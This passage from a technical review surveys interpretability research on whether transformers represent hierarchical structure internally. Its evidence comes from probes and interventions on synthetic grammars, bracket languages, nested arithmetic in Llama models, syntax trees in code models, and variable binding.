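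A second set of probes predicted whether a phrase ended at each token. For phrases just below the root, the probe was right 99.8% of the time on the trained network with relative positions, but also 99.4% of the time on an untrained one, because such endings are so rare that "no" is nearly always correct. Accuracy at the lower levels is more informative. At level 5, it was 98.8% on the trained network and 85.6% on the untrained one.

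A probe that reads the whole string has an unfair advantage, because it can use tokens that the network had not yet processed at the position in question. The researchers therefore also restricted the probe to the activation at a single token, or at that token and its immediate neighbours. At the last token of a phrase, the restricted probe still identified the phrase accurately. Earlier in the phrase, the tokens so far may not determine which phrase it is, just as x y in the example could begin more than one kind of P. In a model that worked this way, the best place to look for the structure of a clause would be its final token or the one after it.

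The lower levels of the tree appeared in earlier layers and earlier in training than the higher levels. In the network with relative positions, the probe identified every phrase just above the tokens after 2,500 training steps, but only 70.9% of those just below the root. By the end of training, it identified 93.3% of the phrases just below the root.

### Attention between the ends of phrases

Dynamic programming needs a way to fetch stored results as well as a place to keep them. To look for one, Allen-Zhu and Li measured how much attention tokens paid to each other and subtracted the average for tokens the same distance apart. The remaining attention concentrated on tokens at the ends of phrases, and it was strongest between the ends of neighbouring phrases. On their account, a network would parse x y x y x roughly as follows:

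1. At token 3, it recognises x y x as a P and stores this in the activation there.
2. At token 5, it recognises y x as a Q.
3. An attention head at token 5 looks back to token 3, where the neighbouring phrase ended, and retrieves the P.
4. The network combines the P and the Q into an S, which it stores at token 5.

The same kind of link also helps the model generate strings. At token 4, a head that attends to token 3 picks up the information that a P has just ended. The current y must therefore begin a Q, so the next token must be x.

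The probes support this account's claim about storage, and the attention averages support its claim about retrieval, but neither shows that the network combines the two as described. Allen-Zhu and Li say identifying the exact algorithm is nearly impossible, because the same calculations can be done in exponentially many orders. In 2023 they concluded that the networks "largely mimic dynamic programming". In the 2025 version of *Physics of Language Models*, they describe the attention patterns as closely aligned with the way information flows in dynamic programming algorithms.

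One of their own comparisons suggests that attention to phrase ends may explain only part of these results. They trained a network whose heads averaged over the last 1, 3, 7 and up to 255 tokens, whatever those tokens were. Its heads could not attend selectively to phrase ends, yet the probe recovered ancestors from it just as well (93.5% at level 2), and it generated valid strings more often than the original GPT-2. It was less accurate than the networks with relative positions, and attention to phrase ends may account for the difference. Blocking this attention in a trained network, as Sharma and colleagues did with brackets, would test that directly.

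### Learning the levels from statistics

The networks had to infer phrases that never appear in the text. *Scaling Laws and Representation Learning in Simple Hierarchical Languages* (Cagnetta, Favero and colleagues, 2025) explains how this is possible using the random hierarchy model, a family of grammars simple enough to analyse mathematically. Every tree has the same shape, with s branches at each node and L levels of branching. Each level has v symbols, each symbol has m equally likely rules chosen at random, and no two symbols can produce the same sequence.

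Suppose a grammar can expand the symbol P into either "x y" or "z z". The surrounding tokens depend on P but not on which pair replaces it, so both pairs have the same statistical relationship with those tokens. A learner can therefore group the pairs without ever seeing the label P. It can then treat the group as a single token and repeat the procedure one level up the tree.

Higher levels take more data because correlations weaken with tree distance. For two tokens at tree distance d, the mean squared correlation across these grammars is approximately

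(1 − f) / (v³ m^d)

where f is the fraction of possible sequences that the rules use. With m = 4, moving from tokens that share a parent (d = 2) to tokens that share only a grandparent (d = 4) divides this by 16. The typical correlation is then a quarter as strong, and detecting it takes about 16 times as many examples. This fits the bottom-up order that Allen-Zhu and Li observed. Cagnetta and colleagues also found that transformers improve more slowly with data than convolutional networks, which apply the same small filter to every part of a string, much as a grammar applies the same rules everywhere.

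If the tree's shape is fixed, the learner doesn't have to work out where phrases end, which removes a large part of the problem. *Deep networks learn to parse uniform-depth context-free languages from local statistics* (2026) analyses grammars that mix rules of two and three symbols, so phrase boundaries vary. It proves that a level-by-level procedure can recover all the rules from strings labelled only with their root symbol, provided the vocabulary is large enough.

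### Brackets and the limits of fixed size

These grammars all have a fixed depth. Bracket languages have no depth limit, because a bracketed string can contain another bracketed string. In *How Can Self-Attention Networks Recognize Dyck-n Languages?*, Ebrahimi, Gelda and Zhang (2020) trained two-layer transformers on strings of up to 50 brackets and tested them on longer ones. They counted a string as correct only if the network predicted all the legal next symbols at every position.

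With two types of bracket, accuracy was 93.3% on strings of 76 to 100 symbols and 58.8% on strings of 102 to 126. Accuracy also fell with depth, from about 94% at depth 10 to 72% at depth 20, but deeper strings tend to be longer, so depth may not be the only cause. These networks received a special symbol at the start of each string. Without it, accuracy was 14.5% on the shorter test strings and close to zero on the longer ones.

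Hayakawa and Sato (2025), in *Theoretical Analysis of Hierarchical Language Recognition and Generation by Transformers*, show that such a starting symbol lets a transformer that cannot attend to later tokens compute position and depth without any other information about position. For example, a head that averages evenly over n tokens gives the starting symbol a weight of 1/n. If opening brackets count as +1 and closing brackets as −1, the same average contains depth divided by n, and dividing that by 1/n gives the depth.

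Ebrahimi and colleagues also compared the attention patterns with the operations of a stack. In the networks with a starting symbol, closing brackets attended to the last bracket still open, as a stack would require. The networks without one showed almost none of this pattern, even on strings of 40 to 50 symbols, where they were nearly perfect. A network could therefore perform well on familiar lengths without a stack-like mechanism, and the difference in performance appeared only on longer strings.

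We should not expect a transformer of fixed size to handle unlimited nesting. *Theoretical Limitations of Self-Attention in Neural Sequence Models* (2019) proves a version of this for "hard" attention, in which each head reads only its highest-scoring position. The proof fixes a few input symbols that score highest, so the heads do not read the other positions. This makes the lowest layer redundant, and repeating the step removes every attention layer. The output then depends on a limited number of symbols, however long the string. But a single wrong bracket almost anywhere can make a string invalid, so the network must get some long strings wrong. Ordinary transformers spread their attention over many positions, so the proof does not apply to them directly.

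Limiting the nesting depth makes the problem manageable for a network with enough layers. *Self-Attention Networks Can Process Bounded Hierarchical Languages* gives a hard-attention network with D + 1 layers that recognises brackets nested up to D deep. For ([{}]), the first three layers can match the curly, square and round brackets in turn, and the fourth can check that none are left unmatched. *Separations in the Representational Capabilities of Transformers and Recurrent Architectures* (2024) proves that, even at depth 2, a single-layer network's width would have to grow in proportion to the length of the string. As *Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods* (2023) points out, nesting in ordinary language rarely goes beyond a few levels, so a depth limit is realistic there.

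### One level per layer

In *An expressivity analysis of hierarchical modelling in deep transformers via bounded-depth grammars*, Nandakumar, Qu and colleagues (2026) extend this idea from brackets to grammars in which no symbol can contain itself. For a grammar of depth d, they construct a transformer with d ordinary blocks followed by 5d + 7 feedforward layers, which have no attention. At depth 6, as in Allen-Zhu and Li's trees, that would be 6 blocks and 37 feedforward layers.

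Each block handles one level of the tree. Attention gathers the parts of a phrase, the MLP looks up the rule that produces them, and the residual stream keeps the result with those from lower levels. The feedforward layers then work back down from the root to find which tokens can come next. An earlier construction needed layers in proportion to the sentence's length, which can grow exponentially with the depth of the tree.

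Using fewer layers makes the network much wider, because every block needs a separate attention head for each possible tree shape. If the root has three parts and every phrase below it can have two or three, there are more than 6.5 billion possible shapes for trees of depth 4. Nandakumar and colleagues acknowledge that their bounds are not tight for a real corpus such as the Penn Treebank. Their theorem also requires all the rules for a given symbol to have the same length, which is not true of Allen-Zhu and Li's grammars. They proved that such a network exists by setting its weights by hand, so the result doesn't show that training would find one.

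A transformer doesn't necessarily need a separate layer for each level of the tree. *Context-Free Recognition with Transformers* (2026) shows that a transformer can recognise any context-free language if it can reuse its layers in a loop and has extra blank tokens to work with. The number of passes grows only with the logarithm of the string's length. This helps most with lopsided trees, such as a long chain of nested brackets, whose depth can be half the length of the string.

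### What carries over to general models

The synthetic experiments show that ordinary next-token training can produce a detailed internal tree, but they are much weaker evidence that a general model builds one for an instruction. Each network trained on only one grammar, which was designed so that local patterns would not be enough. Everyday text offers more shortcuts. Cagnetta and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which the training data fitted both a hierarchical and a flat explanation, and neither transformers nor older networks consistently learned the hierarchical one.

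English grammar also requires far less parsing than the synthetic grammars. Allen-Zhu and Li trained networks on a simplified grammar from the Penn Treebank. A network with 135,000 parameters produced valid sentences about 95% of the time, and one with 1.3 million reached 99%. Networks of those sizes could not learn the hardest synthetic grammar. A general model could therefore write grammatical English without a mechanism as thorough as the one in the networks trained on synthetic grammars.

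When the researchers replaced about 15% of the tokens in a prompt at random, networks trained only on correct strings completed about 30% of the prompts validly. Including errors in the training data raised this to between 60% and 82%, depending on the kind of error. General models learn from text that is full of mistakes, so they may not share this weakness.

The link between layers and depth is harder to test in general models. *A Measure-Theoretic Analysis of Reasoning in Transformers* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) assumes that the number of layers limits the depth of search tree a model can handle in one pass. The researchers trained 54 transformers on a number puzzle. Among the medium and large networks that used absolute position encodings, deep ones always beat wide ones, by up to 11.25 percentage points. With rotary encodings, a form of relative position now common in language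 models, the gap fell below one point, so much of the deep networks' advantage seems to have come from how they handled position.

Zhang and colleagues also gave eight openly available language models tasks in which the result of one tool call feeds into another. At a nesting depth of 8, accuracy ranged from 1% to 15%. When the researchers split the task so that each call to the model handled one level, accuracy rose to between 43% and 99%. One would expect this if a single pass can resolve only a limited number of levels, but splitting the task also makes each prompt shorter and simpler.

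## Nested arithmetic: operator order and intermediate results

Arithmetic is almost as easy to control as an invented grammar, and general models already know its rules. The expression 2 + 3 × 3 has the tree [2 + [3 × 3]], while (2 + 3) × 3 has the tree [[2 + 3] × 3]. Both use the same numbers and operators, but a step-by-step calculation gives 9 and then 11 for the first, and 5 and then 15 for the second. The tree determines the intermediate value, so researchers can look for that number in a model's activations, which is a more definite target than a phrase such as "keys to cabinets" provides.

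### Inside out or a running total

The obvious way to use the tree is to evaluate it from the inside out, starting with the innermost brackets. For sums and differences, however, a running total also works. Hupkes, Veldhoen and Zuidema (2017), in *Visualisation and 'Diagnostic Classifiers'*, compared the two methods on expressions such as (5 − ((2 − 3) + 7)):

| Symbol just read | Inside out: current value | Inside out: set aside | Running total |
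|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | nothing | 5 |
| 2 | 2 | 5 | 3 |
| 3 | −1 | 5 | 6 |
| 7 | 6 | 5 | −1 |
| last bracket | −1 | nothing | −1 |

A network that keeps a running total computes the expression as 5 − 2 + 3 − 7. It must track the minus signs outside each open bracket, but it never computes (2 − 3). After the 3, a probe should therefore find 6 in this network, but −1 and a stored 5 in a network that works from the inside out. Multiplication makes the running total harder to maintain. In 2 + 3 × 3, the total is 5 after the first 3, and the network has to revise it when it reads the multiplication sign.

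A transformer can also do the whole calculation at the last token, because attention gives that position access to all the numbers. In that case, if the model evaluates the expression from the inside out, inner results should appear in earlier layers than outer ones.

### Early probes

Hupkes and colleagues trained recurrent networks, which read one symbol at a time and update a small memory, to evaluate such sums. They then trained linear probes, which they called diagnostic classifiers, to predict the values that a running total and inside-out evaluation would each hold after every symbol. On 5,000 expressions with nine numbers each, the correlation between predicted and true values was 0.95 for the running total and 0.52 for inside-out evaluation. The running total fit poorly on expressions that nest to the right, so it only roughly describes the network's method. The result may not carry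 over to transformers, because a recurrent network must update its memory as each number arrives, which favours a running total.

Russin, Fernandez and colleagues (2021), in *Compositional Processing Emerges in Neural Networks Solving Math Problems*, studied two transformers trained on a large set of math problems. They reasoned that if the vector at the plus sign in (a + b)/c represents the sum, problems with similar sums should have similar vectors there. Across six types of expression, the distance between an operator's vectors in two problems correlated at 0.31 with the difference between its results, in both networks. The correlation with the results of other operators in the same problems was 0.12 in one network and 0.17 in the other. The pattern also held for (a + b)/c + (d + e)/f, which has three levels of operators, but it was weak for the product in expressions like 2 + 3 × 3, where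 the correlations were 0.13 and 0.25.

These networks could attend to both earlier and later tokens in a problem. A decoder-only model cannot store the product of 3 × 3 at the multiplication sign, because it has no access to the second 3 at that position.

In *Tracing and Manipulating Intermediate Values in Neural Math Problem Solvers*, Matsumoto, Heinzerling and colleagues (2023) edited activations as well as measuring correlations. In a six-layer transformer solving a − (b − c), they found a direction in the activations whose strength had a correlation of 0.97 with b. For 617 − (555 − 602), moving the activations along this direction changed the network's answer from 664 to values between about 200 and 1,000, roughly as changing b would. A direction in the next layer also correlated well with b (0.81), but the network used it much less. The experiment doesn't show that the network computes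 b − c, because b is one of the numbers given in the problem.

### Operator order in Llama 3.2-3B

*Interpreting the Latent Structure of Operator Precedence in Language Models* (Yugeswardeenoo, Nukala and colleagues, 2025) is the most direct study of operator order in a general model. The researchers gave Llama 3.2-3B, a small decoder-only model, 8,547 expressions, each with three single-digit numbers, one + or −, and one × or ÷. The operators could appear in either order, with brackets around the first two numbers, around the last two, or absent. The researchers analysed only the 4,401 expressions that the model answered correctly.

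They looked for intermediate values with the logit lens. A language model normally converts only its final activation into a score for each possible next token, by multiplying it by a matrix W_U. The logit lens applies the same step to the activation h_ℓ after an earlier layer ℓ:

scores at layer ℓ = W_U · norm(h_ℓ)

where norm is the model's usual rescaling. The result shows which token the model would write if it stopped at that layer. Unlike a probe, the lens requires no training, so it cannot memorise the labels. It can still miss things. As *PatchLens* (2026) warns, later layers may overwrite the top token, and information that the model relies on may never appear as a top token at all.

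For expressions such as 2 + 3 × 3, the researchers checked whether the lens showed the correct intermediate value, here 9. That value was the top token at some layer in 63.6% of the expressions. It first appeared between layers 16 and 27, most often around layers 18 and 19, and always after an MLP rather than after attention. This is good evidence that the value is present, since 9 is not the token the model is about to write. But with numbers this small, the intermediate value is sometimes also one of the numbers in the prompt, as in 2 + 3 × 1. It would be useful to compare how often the lens shows 5, the result of adding first.

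A linear probe recovered the intermediate value much earlier, from just after layer 0, but the model may not have calculated the value by then. The probe could score well just by combining the input numbers linearly. A sum is a linear function of its two numbers, and a linear formula explains 88% of the variance in the product of two random digits from 1 to 9.

The researchers also set the output of attention to zero in one layer at a time. Without attention in layer 0, the model got 95.7% of the answers wrong, compared with 42.2% for layer 1 and 24.2% for layer 7. They suggest that layer 0 has a key role in establishing the structure of the expression. But removing its attention also delays when tokens first receive information from the context, which might cause as many errors on single additions like 2 + 3. Running the same ablation on single additions would show how much of the effect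 has to do with operator order.

*All for One* (Mamidanna, Rai and colleagues, 2025) used a gentler intervention on a related model, Llama-3-8B, and got a very different result. It replaced each token's activation after the first 15 of the model's 32 layers with its average over other problems of the same form. This kept general information, such as the fact that the prompt is a sum, but removed any information the activation held about the other numbers. The model still correctly answered 99.5% of the A + B + C problems it had originally solved, so for these sums the early layers mainly supplied general context. The sums had no brackets, so the experiment did not test whether that context includes a tree.

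### A single bit of structure

Yugeswardeenoo and colleagues trained another probe to predict, from the activation at an operator in layer 0, whether that operator should be evaluated first or second. It scored 100%. With two operators, there are only two possible orders, and the brackets and operator symbols are enough to determine the right one. An operator inside brackets goes first, and if there are no brackets, × or ÷ goes first. The study did not compare the probe with a baseline given only these symbols.

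A perfect score is also suspicious. The expressions 2 × 3 + 4 and 2 × (3 + 4) both begin with "2 ×". In a decoder-only model, activations depend only on the current and earlier tokens, so the activation at the multiplication sign should be identical in both expressions. But the multiplication is done first in one and second in the other, so no probe on that activation could get both right. Either the probe's test data lacked such pairs, or the tokeniser merged the multiplication sign with the bracket after it. Either way, the probe could have relied on visible symbols.

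The researchers' partial embedding swap is more informative. In 3 + 4 × 5, the correct answer is 23, and adding first would give 35. They exchanged one coordinate at a time between the activations at the plus and multiplication signs, and measured how much each exchange raised the model's score for the answer 35. Then they exchanged the most effective coordinates together until 35 became the top answer. Swapping the two operators would give 3 × 4 + 5 = 17, so an answer of 35 suggests that the intervention changed the order of operations rather than the operators.

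They report that this worked "in multiple instances" and show two examples, but give no success rate. They also chose the coordinates because these raised the score of the token "35", so the swap may have promoted that token without changing how the model evaluated the expression. A fairer test would be to choose the coordinates using one set of expressions and apply them to another, with random coordinates for comparison.

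Nearly half the prompts produced wrong answers, but the study examines only the correct ones, which leaves out some useful evidence. If the model answered 15 to 2 + 3 × 3 and the lens showed 5 as an intermediate value, the 5 would help explain the mistake.

### Decodable values that are not steps

A probe may recover a correct intermediate value that the model doesn't use to produce its answer. The clearest example is Darade and Thorat's digit task, in which the model finds the digit at position D of a number N written in base B. For N = 255, B = 16 and D = 1, the textbook method gives 16, then about 15.9, then 15, and finally the answer, 15. Probes could recover such values, but patching showed that the answer positions used only the value of D from the token where the inner steps were easiest to read.

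The timing is also evidence against the textbook method. The division was most decodable after layer 2, but the answer positions mainly used information taken from that token earlier. Blocking their attention to the token in the last six of the ten layers left accuracy at 99.75%, while blocking it in the first three reduced accuracy to 56%. The researchers then searched for a small set of attention links that could do the task alone. About 20% of the links were enough for 93.4% accuracy, and these carried N, B and D to the answer positions by mostly separate routes.

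Darade and Thorat suggest that the unused values may be by-products. A transformer applies the same weights at every token, so a calculation that is useful at the answer positions may also run elsewhere. This could happen in any transformer, including Llama 3.2-3B. Finding 9 in that model's activations makes inside-out evaluation plausible, but only an intervention can show that the model adds 2 to that 9.

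*Copied, Mixed or Computed?* (Shalev Merin, 2026) shows that probes can mislead in both directions. A probe that compared versions of a question differing in a single digit could identify that digit at the last token of the prompt with an average accuracy of 79% to 88% in three of the four models tested. An ordinary probe, which uses one prompt at a time, reached only 12% to 27% with the same small training set, so a failed probe is weak evidence that a value is absent. A successful probe is also weak evidence that the model calculated the value, because every token that Shalev Merin varied, even an irrelevant colour word, left a trace at the last position. For example, a probe for the result of 3 × 3 may be detecting the two 3s instead.

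To rule this out, Shalev Merin requires the probe to do better than separate copies of the inputs would allow. The activations must also encode a + b more strongly than a − b in addition problems, and the reverse in subtraction problems. Finally, replacing the candidate value with one from another problem, while leaving the copied inputs unchanged, must change the answer. The replacement test did detect an unwritten intermediate result, the country, when Qwen2.5-7B was asked for the capital of the country where a given city is located.

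The results for arithmetic were less encouraging. In two-step problems, where one equation gives a value that another uses, an ordinary probe recovered that value up to 58% of the time at the last token of the prompt. Shalev Merin then replaced all the activations between the first equation and the token before the answer with those from another problem. If the model had been carrying the value forward, the answer should have changed accordingly. The answer changed this way in at most 0.3% of cases, compared with 88% to 90% when replacing the activations at the token of one of the original numbers. The model had answered these problems correctly without writing out any steps, so it must have had another way to combine the numbers.

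### Where the numbers meet

*All for One* suggests one such way. After the 15 layers of averaging, Mamidanna and colleagues blocked all attention between tokens, except that the last token could attend to earlier ones for two more layers. They left the start-of-text marker visible throughout. Llama-3-8B could still solve A + B + C, so it did not need to store A + B at an earlier token. It could collect the three numbers at the last token and combine them there. The same restricted model failed almost completely on simple word problems and Python code.

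Grouping does not affect the answer to A + B + C, but it does affect A − B + C, where A − (B + C) would be wrong. Llama-3-8B answered only 29.6% of the A − B + C problems correctly, even without any intervention. Llama-3.1-8B answered 97.7% correctly and kept nearly all of that accuracy under the restrictions. Combining everything at the last token is therefore compatible with getting the grouping right, at least when there are no brackets.

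Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, looked for signs that Llama and Qwen models work through the tree layer by layer at the last token. If they do, the numbers needed for later steps should remain important until later layers. They erased the activation at each token, layer by layer, and found that in arithmetic every number mattered until about the middle of the network, whatever step it belonged to. They conclude that the models do not build later results from earlier ones.

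This test is inconclusive because Llama-3-8B copies the numbers to the last token at about the same depth. Erasing the originals after that would not affect the answer, even if the last token went on to calculate in stages. But Csordás and colleagues also skipped whole layers of Llama 3.1 70B and found that layers in the second half depended little on one another. That result is harder to reconcile with a long chain of steps in those layers, although the test used word problems and only ten examples. The architecture does allow later layers to handle later steps, as they did in transformers that the team trained from scratch on mathematics.

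### Three or more levels

With more levels, there are more than two possible evaluation orders, and the methods make more distinct predictions. *Exploring Depth Generalization in Large Language Models for Solving Recursive Logic Tasks* (He, 2025) trained small GPT-2 models on formulas built from AND, OR and NOT. Each operator came after its inputs, so the formulas needed no brackets. The training formulas had up to five operators. On formulas with seven, accuracy fell from 70% at depth 4 to 48% at depth 7, where guessing would give 50%. Since length was constant, the extra depth probably caused the decline.

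He also applied the logit lens to five formulas and argues that deeper ones need later layers, as they would if the model evaluated formulas from the inside out. The evidence for this is weak. The model became confident of the correct answer at layer 5 of 6 for all the formulas at depths 3, 4 and 5. Models with four and eight layers also differed by less than one percentage point at every depth tested, which would be surprising if each layer handled one level of nesting.

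Models that can reuse their layers handle deeper nesting better. In *Thinking Deeper, Not Longer* (2026), one such transformer, trained on logical formulas up to depth 8, was still over 90% accurate at depth 14. Ito, Puri and colleagues (2026), in *Universal Transformers for Circuit Computations*, designed a transformer with only 280 learnable parameters that evaluates formulas strictly from the inside out. Given ((1 OR 0) AND (NOT 0)), it counts brackets to find the deepest parts and replaces each with its value, here 1 and 1. On the next pass it evaluates 1 AND 1. Each pass removes a level, so counting brackets is enough to find what to evaluate next. After training on formulas of depth 1 and 2, the model made no errors on deeper ones. But the researchers built the bracket counting into the design, so the result shows that a transformer can evaluate nested formulas this way, not that a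 general model learns to.

The best causal evidence for step-by-step calculation comes from Lin, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Implicit Reasoning in Transformers is Reasoning through Shortcuts*. They trained a 12-layer GPT-2 on problems such as "a = 1 + 4, d = 5 − a, c = 1 + d", which is equivalent to 1 + (5 − (1 + 4)). The model gave only the final answer. After training on problems with up to five steps, it solved 99% of six-step problems and nearly 90% of seven-step ones.

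To see whether the model reused its intermediate results, Lin and colleagues patched in activations from problems with different numbers. In "a = 4 + 6, d = a + 5, c = 1 + d", d is 15. When the other problem used different numbers but also made d equal to 15, patching had an effect during the first two steps but little from the third onwards. When the other problem made d equal to 9, the effect continued. The later steps therefore depended on the value of d and not on the numbers that produced it.

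This worked only when the equations were listed in the order of the calculation, so that the text followed the tree from the inside out. When Lin and colleagues trained the model on equations in varying order, it tended to chain the numbers together directly, like keeping a running total while ignoring the signs outside brackets. That works for addition but fails when a variable is subtracted, as in 5 − a. Leading models from early 2025 had the same weakness when they answered without writing out their steps.

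The same kind of patching could test whether Llama 3.2-3B uses the 9 that the logit lens shows as the model computes 2 + 3 × 3. If it does, replacing the activation that encodes the 9 with the corresponding activation from 2 + 3 × 2 should change the answer from 11 to 8. Replacing it with the one from 2 + 1 × 9, where the product is also 9, should leave the answer at 11.

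## Program code: syntax trees, brackets and scope

Program code has exact trees, as arithmetic does, but its nesting also determines which steps run. Every operation in 2 + 3 × 3 is carried out, whereas an action inside an "if" runs only when the condition holds, and an action inside a loop may run many times or never. This makes code a useful midpoint between grammar and instructions. A parser can produce the correct tree automatically, and running the program shows how the tree affects what the program does.

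### Abstract syntax trees

An abstract syntax tree (AST) shows how the parts of a program nest. This Python function returns the first positive number in a list, or `None` if there isn't one:

```
def first_positive(items):
    for x in items:
        if x > 0: return x
    return None
```

Without some of the finer detail, its tree is:

- function `first_positive`
  - parameter `items`
  - loop `for x in items`
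    - condition `if x > 0`
      - action `return x`
  - action `return None`

The tree is abstract in that it omits colons and indentation, which only mark the grouping. Indenting the last line one more level moves `return None` into the loop, so the function stops after the first number.

| List | As written | `return None` inside the loop |
|---|---|---|
| 5, −2 | 5 | 5 |
| −2, 5 | 5 | None |
| −2, −5 | None | None |

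As with the office instruction, the wrong tree gives the right result in most rows. The two versions differ only when the first positive number comes later in the list.

### AST-Probe

The structural probe recovers links between words, but an AST also has labelled nodes, such as "loop", that stand for whole stretches of code. Hernández López, Weyssow and colleagues (2022), in *AST-Probe*, dealt with this by turning each tree into a sequence of values that a probe can predict. They first gave every branching node exactly two children, merging any node that had only one child with that child and adding filler nodes where there were more than two. Then, for each pair of neighbouring tokens, they recorded the height and label of the lowest node containing both. Suppose the body of a loop consists of `best = x` followed by `break`:

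| Neighbouring tokens | Height of the lowest shared node | Label |
|---|---|---|
| `best` and `=` | 2 | assignment |
| `=` and `x` | 1 | filler |
| `x` and `break` | 3 | block |

A separate list holds labels that belong to a single token, here "break statement" for `break`.

To rebuild the tree, the method first splits the sequence at the greatest height, which is between `x` and `break`. This separates the two statements. The next split separates `best` from `= x`. Deleting the filler node then puts `best`, `=` and `x` side by side under "assignment". Only the order of the heights matters, so the probe does not have to predict their exact values.

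The probe estimates the height for neighbouring tokens i and i + 1 as

‖B(h_i − h_{i+1})‖²

The structural probe's matrix can stretch and skew the activations. Here, training pushes the rows of B to have length 1 and be perpendicular to each other. This makes B an orthogonal projection, which keeps some directions of the activation unchanged and discards the rest. The restriction limits what the probe can compute and lets the researchers measure how many directions the syntax occupies. For the labels, the probe learns one vector per label and picks the label whose vector best matches B(h_i − h_{i+1}).

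Hernández López and colleagues trained the probe on 20,000 snippets in each of three programming languages. They tested five models, four trained on code and one, RoBERTa, trained only on English. A recovered node counted as correct if its label and its first and last tokens were all right. The F1 score combines the share of predicted nodes that are correct with the share of true nodes that the probe finds. At each model's best layer, the scores were:

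| Input to the probe | Python | JavaScript | Go |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeBERT word vectors without context | 0.36 | 0.37 | 0.46 |
| The same vectors, after untrained layers | 0.37 | 0.36 | 0.47 |
| RoBERTa | 0.68 | 0.66 | 0.77 |
| CodeBERTa | 0.67 | 0.65 | 0.78 |
| CodeT5 | 0.70 | 0.67 | 0.78 |
| CodeBERT | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.81 |
| GraphCodeBERT | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.82 |

Scores peaked in the middle layers, and the probe did best with 64 to 128 of the 768 available dimensions.

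The code models score far above untrained layers, but RoBERTa nearly matches them, so most of that lead does not come from training on code. Brackets and keywords mark much of a program's structure, and a model trained on English has also learned to use punctuation. The study did not include a baseline that predicts the tree from brackets and keywords alone, which would show how much they explain. It also did not report scores by depth or change the activations to test whether the models use the tree.

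### Syntax in larger models

Later studies disagree about where models represent syntax and how much they represent. *Neuron-Guided Interpretation of Code LLMs* (Yin, Gu and Shen, 2025) examined Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, which are far larger than the models above. A probe for AST nodes did best in the lower layers and worst in the middle ones, the reverse of the earlier pattern. The middle layers changed least when the same code appeared with different wording or syntax, so they may represent what the code does more than how it is written. The two studies used different probes and different models, and either difference could explain the disagreement.

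Anand, Verma and colleagues (2024), in *A Critical Study of What Code-LLMs (Do Not) Learn*, found gaps in what models with 110 million to 3.7 billion parameters encode about code. They compared the pairs of tokens that an attention head links with the pairs that are close together in the abstract syntax tree (AST). Heads linked keywords, operators and brackets to one another, and names to other names, but they mostly failed to link the two groups, such as the word "if" with the variable it tests. The activations also carried too little information to distinguish kinds of name, such as a function's name and its parameters.

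Earlier studies reached more favourable conclusions by counting only attention weights above 0.3. This threshold discards over 99.5% of the weights and favours heads that attend to the next token. With a threshold of 0.05, Anand and colleagues found that the models captured at most about 40% of the syntactic pairs, and that larger models captured fewer. The result for larger models may be partly due to the method, which scores the best single head in each layer. A model that spreads the syntactic pairs across many heads would score poorly.

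In *CoHalLo*, Jia, Sang and colleagues (2025) used AST-Probe to find faulty lines in AI-written code. They trained small models such as CodeBERT to detect faulty code, recovered syntax trees from their activations, and compared these with the code's actual trees to see which parts of the code had influenced the models' predictions. The line ranked first was faulty 43% of the time, and the top five included a faulty line 74% of the time. Because this method analyzes finished code with a second model, it doesn't show what the model that wrote the code represented.

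### Closing brackets

Language models can write useful programs and still get the number of closing brackets wrong. Rai, Moran and colleagues (2025), in *Failure by Interference*, studied this error in seven models with 124 million to 7 billion parameters. A typical prompt asks for code that prints the string 454 and begins it with `print(str(str(454`, so the model has to add three closing brackets. Each model has separate tokens for one, two, three and four closing brackets, and it must choose among them in one step. All seven models were nearly perfect with one or two brackets, but not with more:

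| Model | Three brackets | Four brackets |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 49% | 0% |
| GPT-2 Medium | 93% | 0% |
| GPT-2 Large | 88% | 0% |
| GPT-2 XL | 0% | 0% |
| Llama2-7b | 100% | 1% |
| CodeLlama-7b | 98% | 87% |
| Pythia-6.9b | 100% | 83% |

Attention heads and MLP neurons add their outputs to the residual stream, so each one raises or lowers the score of every possible next token. Rai and colleagues applied the logit lens to each component separately and checked whether it scored the correct closing token above the other three. Most of the accurate components were reliable for only one number of brackets. Of CodeLlama's 1,024 heads, 27 reached 70% accuracy for a single number, six for two, and one for all four. The head that reached it for all four, in layer 30, was almost always right and did better than the whole model, which averaged 96%.

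Neurons are more limited because each one can only push forwards or backwards along a single fixed direction. One CodeLlama neuron pushes backwards to favour one closing bracket and forwards to favour four, but its forward push also favours three, which adds noise when the answer is four. Most components were similarly imprecise. The model's choice is the sum of many such contributions, and errors occur when the unreliable components outweigh the reliable ones.

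If so, strengthening the reliable components should correct the errors. The researchers' steering method, RASTEER, ranks components by how many of the four cases they handle and how precisely they favour the right token. It then multiplies the outputs of the top ones by between 1.1 and 2. Strengthening ten heads raised GPT-2 XL's accuracy from 0% to about 100% on both three and four brackets. With up to 60 heads strengthened, every model reached about 100% on every case, except GPT-2 Small on four brackets. Strengthening neurons alone did little, particularly in the smaller models.

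The method strengthens the same heads in every case, and accuracy on one and two brackets stayed nearly perfect, so it does not simply push the models towards longer runs of brackets. The models therefore already had the information they needed to answer correctly, and they had it in more than one place. In Pythia, strengthening either of two non-overlapping sets of four heads was enough to reach about 100% accuracy, so deleting one set might do no harm even if the model normally uses it. On HumanEval, a standard set of programming problems, strengthening 20 heads changed the scores of CodeLlama and Pythia by less than one percentage point and raised Llama2's from 11.6% to 17.1%.

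These results don't show that the models keep a stack. The prompts contain only round brackets, so a counter is enough. No bracket closes before the end of the prompt, so even a count of opening brackets gives the right answer. The best CodeLlama head attends mainly to the first function name whose bracket is still open. In these prompts, that is always `print`, which is also the first function name, so the head may not be tracking which brackets are open. The prompt `print(str(8) + str(19` would distinguish counting all opening brackets from counting only those still open, because it has three opening brackets but needs only two more closing ones. A prompt such as `print([str(819`, which must end in `)])`, would test whether the model also tracks the order of the open brackets.

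### Variables and scope

To follow a program, a model also has to match each name to its value, a task called variable binding. In `first_positive`, the `x` in `return x` is the current item in the loop. Another function could have its own `x` with a different value, because a variable's scope is normally limited to the function that defines it.

In *How Do Transformers Learn Variable Binding in Symbolic Programs?*, Wu, Geiger and Millière (2025) trained a 12-layer transformer on programs made up of variable assignments. A program might contain the lines `b = 8`, `q = b` and `z = q`, mixed with irrelevant ones, and end with a query for the value of `z`. The model has to follow the chain back to 8. Programs had 16 assignments and chains of up to four steps, and the trained model answered over 99.9% of new programs correctly.

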